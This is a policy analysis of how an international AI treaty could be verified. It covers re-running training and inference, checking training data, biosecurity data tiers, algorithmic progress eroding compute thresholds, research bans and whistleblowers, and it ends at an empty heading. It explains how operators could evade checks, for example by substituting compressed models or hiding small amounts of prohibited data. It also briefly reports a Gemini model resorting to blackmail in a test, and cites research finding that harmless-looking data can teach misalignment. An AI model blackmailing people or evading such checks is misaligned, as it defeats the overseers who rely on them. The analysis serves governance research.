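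Researchers have defeated the original method that Shavit built on, and nobody has proved that any replacement is secure. That method was meant to stop outsiders from claiming someone else's model. A government that breaks a treaty would be a stronger opponent, because it has the true record and might spend more on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit sees one advantage for inspectors, who can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheat never knows every test a forgery must pass.

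Newer training methods are harder to check. When a model learns by attempting tasks, its own attempts become training data, so the developer can't hand over that data in advance. This kind of training is now standard for frontier models, and the best defenses against forgery don't yet work for it.

### Comparing inference outputs

The operator of a data center that mostly serves customers would report the questions it received, the model it used and the answers the model gave. An inspector could put some of the same questions to the same model and compare the answers. They may differ even if the report is accurate, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question.

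Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. In one experiment, a large model was given the same question 1,000 times, on settings that should always produce the same answer, and it produced 80 different answers. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that these small errors rarely change the choice of any single token (a word or part of a word), but every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the answers diverge after the first difference.

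In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid this problem. The inspector feeds the reported answer into a trusted copy of the model, rather than generating a new answer, and checks each token given the reported tokens before it, so an early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. The check also takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

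The method uses the way models choose words. For each possible next token *i*, the model calculates a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T (the "temperature") that controls how varied the answers are, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the inspector can reproduce them exactly if the operator reports its seed. The inspector then works out which token should have been chosen and subtracts the reported token's total from that token's total. The difference is zero if the two tokens are the same, and usually small if rounding changed the choice between tokens with close totals. If the difference is often large, the operator probably used another model or other settings.

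In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished honest outputs from those of a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. This kind of substitution matters for a treaty because an operator that reported serving a large model but ran a version that needed less computation would have chip time left over, while its reported work would still appear to account for all its chip time.

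Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. Detection was harder when honest outputs came from two types of chip, because the normal differences were then larger. With two chip types, the basic version of the method couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in the biggest model in the study, which has 30 billion weights, but it could when both sides used the same hardware. Karvonen and colleagues tested for wrong settings and faulty software, not for hidden training. Their method can confirm the answers that an operator reports, but finding work that the operator left out also requires the accounting of chip time.

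Inspectors checking a rival country's work face a dilemma over which chips to use. If an American inspector re-runs Chinese work on Nvidia chips, differences between those and the original Huawei chips could hide small deceptions. Using Huawei chips makes the comparison more precise, but China could have tampered with them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer convert its program to run on the inspector's hardware as an extra check. Imitating the foreign chip in software would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip itself.

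A treaty could avoid some of this by requiring developers to make inference exactly repeatable, so that any mismatch would be suspicious. Baker and colleagues identify six causes of variation and a remedy for each, such as using whole numbers, which computers can add in any order with the same result. *LLM-42* describes another method, in which the system recalculates tokens under fixed conditions before it sends them to the user.

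In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could replace both the re-running and the trusted cluster. Such a proof shows the inspector that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. But according to figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite, producing one took about 44 minutes per token for a model with only 7 billion weights.

Inspectors can re-run only the questions that someone has saved, which raises a separate concern about customers' privacy. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference. But some customers, including hospitals and armed forces, may not want an AI company to keep their questions. These customers could hold the records themselves, or the operator could delete everything except a small random sample after a few days.

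### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. These are the ratings for the ones that could help show what a known data center is doing:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, classifiers with cooperative operators, rough power monitoring, physical inspection |
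| Near-term engineering | Classifiers that withstand deception, power monitoring that recognizes AI, limited reports from the security features in today's chips |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, certificates for whole training runs, re-running with secure training records, guarantee processors |
| Speculative | Training that starts only after several governments approve it cryptographically |

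Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Of the six verification mechanisms, only physical inspection is fully deployable today, and inspectors can't tell from a visit what the chips are computing. Counters on chips would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and roll out, so even if work had started in April 2026, they would come into general use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious view when sources disagreed. Unpublished government or company projects could be further along.

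Two pilots are testing parts of the second and third approaches on real hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both failures and successes.

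Amodo's account gives no results from either pilot, so it is evidence of activity but not yet of success. The Lucid project addresses the larger gap because it tests the equipment against people trying to deceive it. Both pilots are far smaller than a frontier data center. Even if they succeed, developers will still have to show that the methods work across thousands of chips and against a government.

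*Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a large group led by Oxford researchers, gives the most optimistic timetable. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. It proposes that states install narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centers and build a separate data center, verified by both sides, where computers could check secret information without revealing it.

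The first part includes "digital perimeters", which fix a record of a cluster's traffic so that the operator can't change it later. The second resembles Shavit's trusted cluster but is larger. With this split, the parties have to trust only the new equipment around the AI chips and the machines in one special facility, not the millions of chips already in use. The scheme could therefore be ready before the secure chips that Ansari describes.

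Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder: developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, better algorithms quickly reduce the computation needed, and the treaty covers secret military and intelligence work. They still judged that rules on data center computations could be verified after five years of serious effort, though not today.

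That forecast depends on when the effort begins. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 for devices such as guarantee processors, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware after an announcement in 2025. At $30,000 per chip, $10 million would buy about 330 H100s, a third as many as in the trusted cluster that took 29 days to re-run 1% of one training run.

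## Checking the training data

An inspector who repeats part of a training run needs the developer's data, and a treaty could also restrict that data directly. It could bar developers from training on certain material, such as weapons designs or experimental results on dangerous viruses. It could also require them to disclose the sources of their data, or limit how much of it other AI models generated.

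Baker and colleagues mention a limit on weapons data as one way to restrict military models. They add that small models, which a treaty on frontier AI wouldn't cover, are often good enough for narrow military tasks. Disclosing the training data would mainly help inspectors choose later tests. If they know that a model was trained on many texts about hacking, they know to test its hacking ability.

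Model-written data is worth limiting because it allows distillation, and also because a model can pick up unwanted traits from the model that wrote its training examples. Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*). They traced both traits largely to the model that had written its examples. For some small sets of examples, having a different model write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the examples did not. An inspector would therefore want to know who or what wrote the data, as well as what it contains.

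### A proposal for hazardous biological data

The most developed recent proposal concerns data on viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), with tighter controls at each level:

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Logged, with monitoring and download limits |
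| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Also proof of the user's identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Also approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Also screening in advance |

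Most data would stay open. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, puts the restricted share at an estimated 1%.

In a secure research environment, scientists bring their programs to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop users from taking out the weights of models trained on that data. Such environments would suit a treaty because an inspector could visit a known site and read its access logs. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that they work for large-scale AI training.

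Under one proposal, the US Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules that bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it and could appeal against decisions. The rules would cover only newly created data, so anything already public would stay public. They would also need to apply in every country with major biological laboratories, since a developer could otherwise get the data abroad.

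Some evidence suggests that such controls would make a difference. When the developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out data on certain viruses, the models did worse on tasks about those viruses. But the levels assume that dangerous abilities come mainly from data on how viruses behave, not from genetic sequences alone, and this assumption may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the framework if models could learn enough from sequences.

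Restricting only the risky data is also difficult. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify in advance the data points that enable a risky prediction but not a related beneficial one. The main option is to exclude large amounts of data, which harms legitimate research.

### Testing whether the reported data produced the model

Access controls restrict who gets the data, but they don't show what a particular model learned from. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a way to check a developer's report. The developer hands over the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The inspector then makes four checks:

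1. **Starting point and order.** The developer must calculate a random seed from the hashes of all the data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character would produce a completely different order, so a cheat can't easily find a second data set that fits the same checkpoints.
2. **Memorization.** A model does slightly better on data it has just seen than on similar data it has never seen. The inspector tests 1% of the data in each segment of the run, to see whether the model had just learned from it.
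3. **Size of the changes.** The inspector measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
4. **Re-running.** The inspector repeats the suspicious segments, plus a few chosen at random.

The memorization check uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a piece of data:

memorization = average loss on held-out data − loss on the item

Held-out data are items the developer kept out of training. If the report is true, memorization of an item should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it.

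Without the re-running, the checks require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would take 1,000 H100s about 38 days.

Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments and then simulated several deceptions. When they joined two different runs, the weights jumped and the model showed no sign of having memorized the earlier data. When they faked checkpoints by averaging real ones, the memorization check detected the fakes. The same kind of check also detected when a developer claimed to have used more data than it had.

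Undisclosed extra data was harder to detect. The memorization check can't find it because the inspector doesn't know which items to test. In the researchers' experiments, the added data caused unusually large changes in the weights, and re-running the segment confirmed that something was wrong. But the smallest addition they tried was 5% of one segment, or about 0.3% of the whole run, and they warn that the method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

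The memorization effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest one tested had only 1 billion weights. The method can handle data that arrives in large batches, but not the data a model generates during reinforcement learning.

### What researchers have built since

Several newer methods address individual weaknesses. *PoTS* (2025) checks training while it is under way. The inspector trains a copy of the model, compares it with the developer's at the same steps, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than normal variation would explain. This could expose deception early, but the inspector has to repeat the training steps and needs the developer's data.

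*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed for checking. It records one fingerprint for all the checkpoints in an epoch, which is one full pass through the data, and keeps only the segments that the inspector later selects. Temporary storage still has to hold a whole epoch, so the method may save little in a frontier run that goes through most of its data only once.

Other researchers use zero-knowledge proofs to keep the data secret. With *ZKPROV* (2025), an authority such as a hospital certifies a data set, and the developer proves, without revealing the data or the weights, that its model was trained on that data set. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data. It combines records of the permitted data sets with proofs of which batches the developer used.

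A treaty that bans certain data needs evidence that a developer did not use it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed this as an unsolved problem. *Training Witnesses* (2026) offers a method with formal guarantees. It checks random samples of the training computation and uses a compact summary of the data to limit the resources needed. The inspector can increase confidence by checking more samples. This method comes closest to what a treaty would need, but such a proof covers only the training that the inspector knows about.

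### Why completeness is the hard part

A developer can report all of its ordinary data truthfully and leave out one small, prohibited set. Baker and colleagues therefore say that their plan could verify a rule on 90% of a frontier model's data, but might not be able to verify a rule on 100%. Breaking the stricter rule may take very little computation.

Suppose a developer reports training a model on 10 trillion tokens in the 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but secretly adds 10 million tokens of prohibited data, or one millionth of the reported total. An inspector won't find the prohibited data by sampling 1% of the reported tokens, or even by reading all 10 trillion, because the developer left it out of the report.

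The inspector can still look for traces in the computation. The table divides the run into 10,000 segments of a billion tokens each and assumes that the extra data is packed into as few segments as possible:

| Undisclosed data | Share of the training set | Extra time on 32,000 H100s | Chance that 100 random re-runs include an affected segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 10% | 9 days | Over 99.9% |
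| 28 billion tokens | 0.28%, the smallest share that Choi and colleagues tested | 6 hours | 24% |
| 10 million tokens | 0.0001% | 8 seconds | 1% |

The inspector would have to re-run 95% of the training to have a 95% chance of including the segment with the 10 million tokens. If the same tokens were spread evenly over the run, every segment would be affected, but by only 1,000 extra tokens in a billion. The effect would probably be lost among the small differences that hardware causes. Eight seconds would not show up in an accounting of chip time either.

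Small additions to the training data can be enough to give a model some abilities. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost about $80 even for the largest model.

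The cost of recovery rose with model size, and frontier models are much larger. Even so, $80 of compute is so far below any plausible threshold that inspectors could not detect the extra training by counting chips or measuring power use. A developer could also do the training after an inspector had approved the model. A complete ban on certain virus data would therefore depend mostly on controlling access to the data, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, and on testing what finished models can do.

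A rule about large shares is much easier to check. Suppose a treaty requires at least 90% of a model's data to come from listed sources. If the true share is 80%, a random sample of 1,000 documents of similar length will usually give an estimate within 2.5 percentage points of that, which is enough to show a breach. If the developer instead leaves a trillion tokens out of its report, it has to explain the nine days of computing used to train on them.

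The inspector must still establish where each sampled document came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could point to the document's place in a public data set, name the company that supplied it, or provide the program that generated it. They caution that someone might have tampered with these sources too.

### Data that looks harmless

Even if the developer reports everything, the inspector still has to recognize what is prohibited. Suppose the 10 million tokens are in the reported data as 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. A 1% sample would contain 100 million documents, of which about 100 would be prohibited. If the screening software wrongly flagged one lawful document in 10,000, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. A team could review that many by hand, but it would find the prohibited documents only if the software had flagged them too.

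Baker and colleagues list several ways to screen data, such as looking for unusual word frequencies or having a capable AI model read it. These methods are better suited to enforcing rules about the data's subject matter than rules about how a model later behaves. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data that looks harmless to monitoring software can still teach a model misaligned behavior. Passing a data audit would therefore not show that the model is safe.

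### Reasons to refuse access

Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to disclose its data, weights and code to an inspector, and they assume that the inspector will keep these secure. Many developers would refuse. Training data can include private messages or medical records from people who never agreed to let a foreign inspector read them. The choice and proportions of the data are also trade secrets, because a competitor who knew them could build a better model with the same chips. A full list of sources might also expose the developer to copyright claims.

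One answer is the kind of trusted cluster that Shavit proposed for re-running, though Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Software that screens for hazardous virus data needs some description of that data, which could itself be dangerous in the wrong hands. The cluster would therefore also have to hide the inspector's tests from the developer.

A treaty could instead let developers withhold a small part of their data for privacy or commercial reasons. But in the example, 1% of the data would be 100 billion tokens, 10,000 times the size of the prohibited addition.

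## Restricting know-how and research

A developer that obeys every limit on chips and data can still build a stronger model by finding a better way to train it. As algorithms improve, a treaty with a fixed compute threshold permits stronger models every year.

### How fast a threshold loses its force

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this improvement. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into one ability score per model, C, and related it to the model's training computation, F:

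C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much ability grows with computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues took k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. It averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of

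e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The three families gave very different values of k, so the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, and a developer that can learn from a stronger model's outputs might need even less computation.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Scher and Thiergart use an older figure of about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached an existing level of ability with the least computation and found a factor of 16 to 60 a year. A LessWrong commenter objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms.

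The table shows how many H100s someone would need to reach, in 90 days, the ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today:

| | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixteenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| After one year | 11,000 | 5,400 | 2,000 |
| After two years | 3,600 | 890 | 130 |
| After three years | 1,200 | 150 | 8 |

A cluster of 150 H100s draws about 200 kilowatts, far below what satellites reliably detect. It contains one in every 150,000 of the chips in the world at the end of 2025, and no inventory will be accurate enough to show that so few are missing. At the sixfold rate, the run would also become legal under MIRI's draft treaty after about two and a half years, because it would need less than the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

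The lower rows are less certain than the upper ones. Ho and colleagues warn that the rate may depend on the scale of the run, but they had too little data to test this. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a larger advantage over its predecessor at larger scales. If other inventions behave the same way, they help small runs less than large ones.

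A recent disclosure suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is already too high for some frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has favored a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. At the sixfold annual rate, lowering a threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of algorithmic progress.

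In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out the strongest Claude models having used more, and that what matters is how much computation the dangerous abilities take. That correction is fair, but it delays the problem only briefly, because an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ in the same 15 months.

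### Would a treaty slow the rate?

The table assumes that research continues at its present speed. A treaty that took chips away from researchers would probably slow it, because they find out which ideas work by training models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

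If a treaty cut research compute to a tenth but left the staff unchanged, algorithmic progress would continue at about 35% of its former speed. If the compute needed for a training run had been falling sixfold a year, it would then fall about 1.9-fold a year. After three years, the run would take roughly 4,800 chips instead of 150. If the staff also shrank to a tenth, the run would take about 19,000.

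The exponents are only a modeling choice, and a treaty would also change what researchers work on. A company barred from using more chips has a stronger reason to find ways to do more with the chips it has. AI agents also supply a growing share of the research labor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests.

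Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers work faster will also give them more chips for experiments. The disagreement matters for a treaty because inspectors can slow research by limiting chips, which they can count, if experiments are the bottleneck. If labor is the bottleneck, a hidden project with good AI agents and few chips could keep going.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting experiments by letting AI companies use no more than 15% of their computing power for research that makes models more capable. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an auditor would check their disclosures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

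The auditor would have to tell this research apart from safety research, which often uses the same models, code and chips. In the supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would not hold up against companies that try to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misreport what it uses 60,000 of them for, almost twice the number in the forbidden run.

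### What MIRI's draft would forbid

MIRI's draft treaty restricts the ideas as well as the chips. It exists in two versions: *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a longer report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The online version restricts research into:

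- better methods for creating frontier models, including those that only save computation
- training methods for scattered sites or consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- the manufacture of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international agency would sort this research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" work. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing. It would not cover methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as prompting, so developers could keep improving the instructions they give a finished model.

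Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. First, even if the computation needed for a given AI capability fell only threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and nobody could or should monitor those. Second, progress also comes in jumps, which give inspectors little warning. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Third, an entirely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

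Inspectors would look for forbidden research partly by examining training runs. In the online draft, developers must submit their training code before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors compare the methods in such runs with a list of approved ones, and treat any unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. This is probably the most practical check in the scheme, since a better algorithm improves a model only when someone trains with it. But runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Three H100s can perform almost 10²² FLOP in 90 days, so a small team could test many ideas without telling anyone, and a violator could later use the results on a hidden cluster.

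### Writing the boundary into law

A ban needs a legal definition of the forbidden knowledge. China drafted one for the narrower purpose of export control on October 16, 2026, when its government proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover a company that deploys a restricted model abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would also exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

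The draft shows that a government can list AI know-how in enough detail for companies to apply for licenses. But a treaty couldn't simply adopt the list, because export controls restrict what crosses a border, while a research ban would have to restrict research at home. The exemption for public technology makes sense for knowledge that can no longer be withdrawn, but in a treaty it would need a cutoff date. Otherwise, a researcher could exempt a new method by publishing it. Foreign users who can query a model through an interface can also collect its answers to train another model, which is called distillation.

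American law contains a much stricter precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, a doctrine called "born secret". In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech. The government has also put secrecy orders on hundreds of patents related to cryptography, as the online draft notes, but public research in the field flourished anyway.

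A publication ban is easy to verify, since inspectors can read what researchers publish. It would slow the spread of ideas between companies and countries, but it would also make the remaining research harder to monitor, because inspectors learn a good deal about a country's AI work from its papers.

*Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts, instead proposes making all AI research public. Under the plan, the United States and China also agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. If one side objects to something the other is doing, they discuss banning that specific thing. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that this transparency would roughly mean everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, and could run the same experiments.

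Under full openness, inspectors would not have to prove that nobody is working on an idea, and each side would know how little computation a dangerous model takes. But every hidden project would also get the best available methods, which would make each undeclared chip more dangerous. The plan accepts this because it expects inspectors to monitor every cluster large enough to use those methods. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure undermines that assumption. The weakness of a ban is that inspectors may not notice a breach.

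### Registers, interviews and auditors

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can do this research. Even fewer can lead a frontier project. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

A register of specialists would help inspectors notice when several of them leave their jobs at once and nobody can say where they went. Under the online draft, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers, penalizes violations and takes confidential reports of accidental discoveries. International inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

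Inspectors might interview ten colleagues separately about what they worked on last spring and compare their answers with the computing records. This can expose a hastily invented cover story, but a government can prepare its staff or sit in on the interviews. Before the 2003 war, UN inspectors in Iraq had trouble getting scientists to speak without an official or a tape recorder present. Interviewing scientists abroad, with their families along, puts less pressure on them, but few governments would allow it.

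An auditor inside a laboratory would see more, including what the laboratory most wants to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the problem. METR did not have unrestricted access, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which findings depended on the redacted material. A treaty could use the same arrangement as a form of managed access, but it would be asking a lot of rival governments to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

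### Objections to restricting research

A ban on publishing and teaching parts of computer science would interfere with free inquiry far more than a limit on chips would. The same mathematics can make both frontier models and medical models cheaper to train. Researchers would also face penalties under definitions that the international agency's director could change immediately, since the online draft lets a change stand for thirty days before the agency's council has to approve it.

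Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that a treaty limiting only computation lets models improve through algorithms, and that their ban would still allow application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. Anyone who shares their fear of human extinction may accept such a ban. It would be disproportionate for a treaty with a more modest aim, such as advance notice of large training runs. Their better argument is that if algorithms keep improving, governments enforcing a limit will have to monitor ever smaller computers, which also threatens liberty.

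Another objection is that a register of scientists and their movements would be very useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled AI development would concentrate power far more, and they suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. These safeguards might restrain the international agency, but they would do less to restrain a national police force that keeps the same list.

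Critics can also doubt that a ban on ideas is feasible, since nobody can inspect a thought and a researcher may discover an improvement while working on something lawful. The draft provides for such discoveries with its confidential reports. The ban can be useful without stopping every idea, because large gains usually depend on many experiments run by teams of skilled people. Catching such a team depends heavily on whether one of its members reveals the work.

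### The chance that someone reports it

If each of 500 people on a secret project independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. With 30 people, it is about 14%. The formula is the same as the one for re-running random segments of a training run.

The formula treats each person's decision as independent, but the same security service vetted everyone on a secret project, and they all face the same punishment. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the state has secured everyone's silence and a 10% chance that it has failed, in which case each person has a 5% chance of talking. Each person's average chance of talking is still 0.5%, but the chance of a report from 500 people drops from 92% to 10%, and hiring more people hardly raises it. Secrecy within the project also makes a report less likely. If only 50 of the 500 know that the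 work is illegal, the original formula gives a 22% chance. Dependence between people's decisions can also help inspectors, because one person who speaks out safely may encourage others.

Automation makes the problem worse. If AI agents did enough of the coding and experiments for 30 people to do the work of 500, the second figure in the calculation would apply to the project instead of the first. Inspectors could read the agents' logs at a declared laboratory, but they would not have access to the logs at a hidden one.

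A treaty can try to raise each person's chance of reporting. The online draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevents reporting, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treat retaliation as a separate violation. It also calls for incentives, which could be modeled on American securities law, where whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in large cases. A treaty agency might never collect a fine from a state, so it would need its own fund to pay rewards. If protection and rewards raised each person's yearly chance of reporting from 0.5% to 1.5%, the chance that someone on a team of 30 would report that year would rise from 14% to 36%.

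### A secret that thousands kept

The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest reason to doubt that insiders will report violations. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed many thousands of people at sites across the country. Western governments had suspicions, particularly after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they didn't know how large the program was. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

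If each of 10,000 employees had had an independent 0.5% yearly chance of reporting, about 50 would have reported every year. One senior defector in roughly 15 years suggests a yearly rate closer to one in 150,000 per employee. At that rate, a project with 500 people would have about a 0.3% chance of exposure in a year.

The comparison is harsh, because Soviet citizens could seldom travel, had no protected channel for reports, and often knew only the harmless part of their work. Employees of American AI companies are far freer, and more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed the July letter on pacing AI development. But this difference creates a problem for a treaty, because whistleblowers would give China better information about the United States than the United States would get about China. American negotiators could reasonably refuse to count the two countries' whistleblower programs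 as equal safeguards.

### Skills that don't travel on paper

Even if a hidden project obtains every published method, it may lack the skill to use them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that bomb designers depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from colleagues and can't fully write down. If design and testing stopped for long enough, they argued, this knowledge would die out with its holders, and new designers would have to reinvent part of it. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the first Soviet test didn't take place until 1949. A shortage of plutonium accounts for much of that delay, so the case doesn't show how much missing skill contributed.

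Frontier AI also seems to depend on tacit knowledge. Luan's estimate and McCandlish's belief that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors both suggest this. If a treaty broke up the leading teams, some of this knowledge would fade. Governments could pay the researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for former Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War.

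Still, this will probably slow AI development less than it slowed the development of nuclear weapons. A team can test a training method in days on a few chips, while a bomb designer needed a nuclear test. Code records many of the steps exactly, and experienced staff often move between companies. The weights of AI agents that can run experiments also contain part of the skill, so a state that copied such a model would gain some of a laboratory's experience.

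## Finding hidden models and copies

A state that wants a rival laboratory's model can copy it instead of training its own, because a trained model is stored as a file. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill one terabyte, and an exact copy works as well as the original. Inspectors under the INF Treaty who watched workers destroy a missile knew that one fewer existed. Watching an operator delete a model's file doesn't show that the model is gone, because there may be other copies.

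### One server is enough

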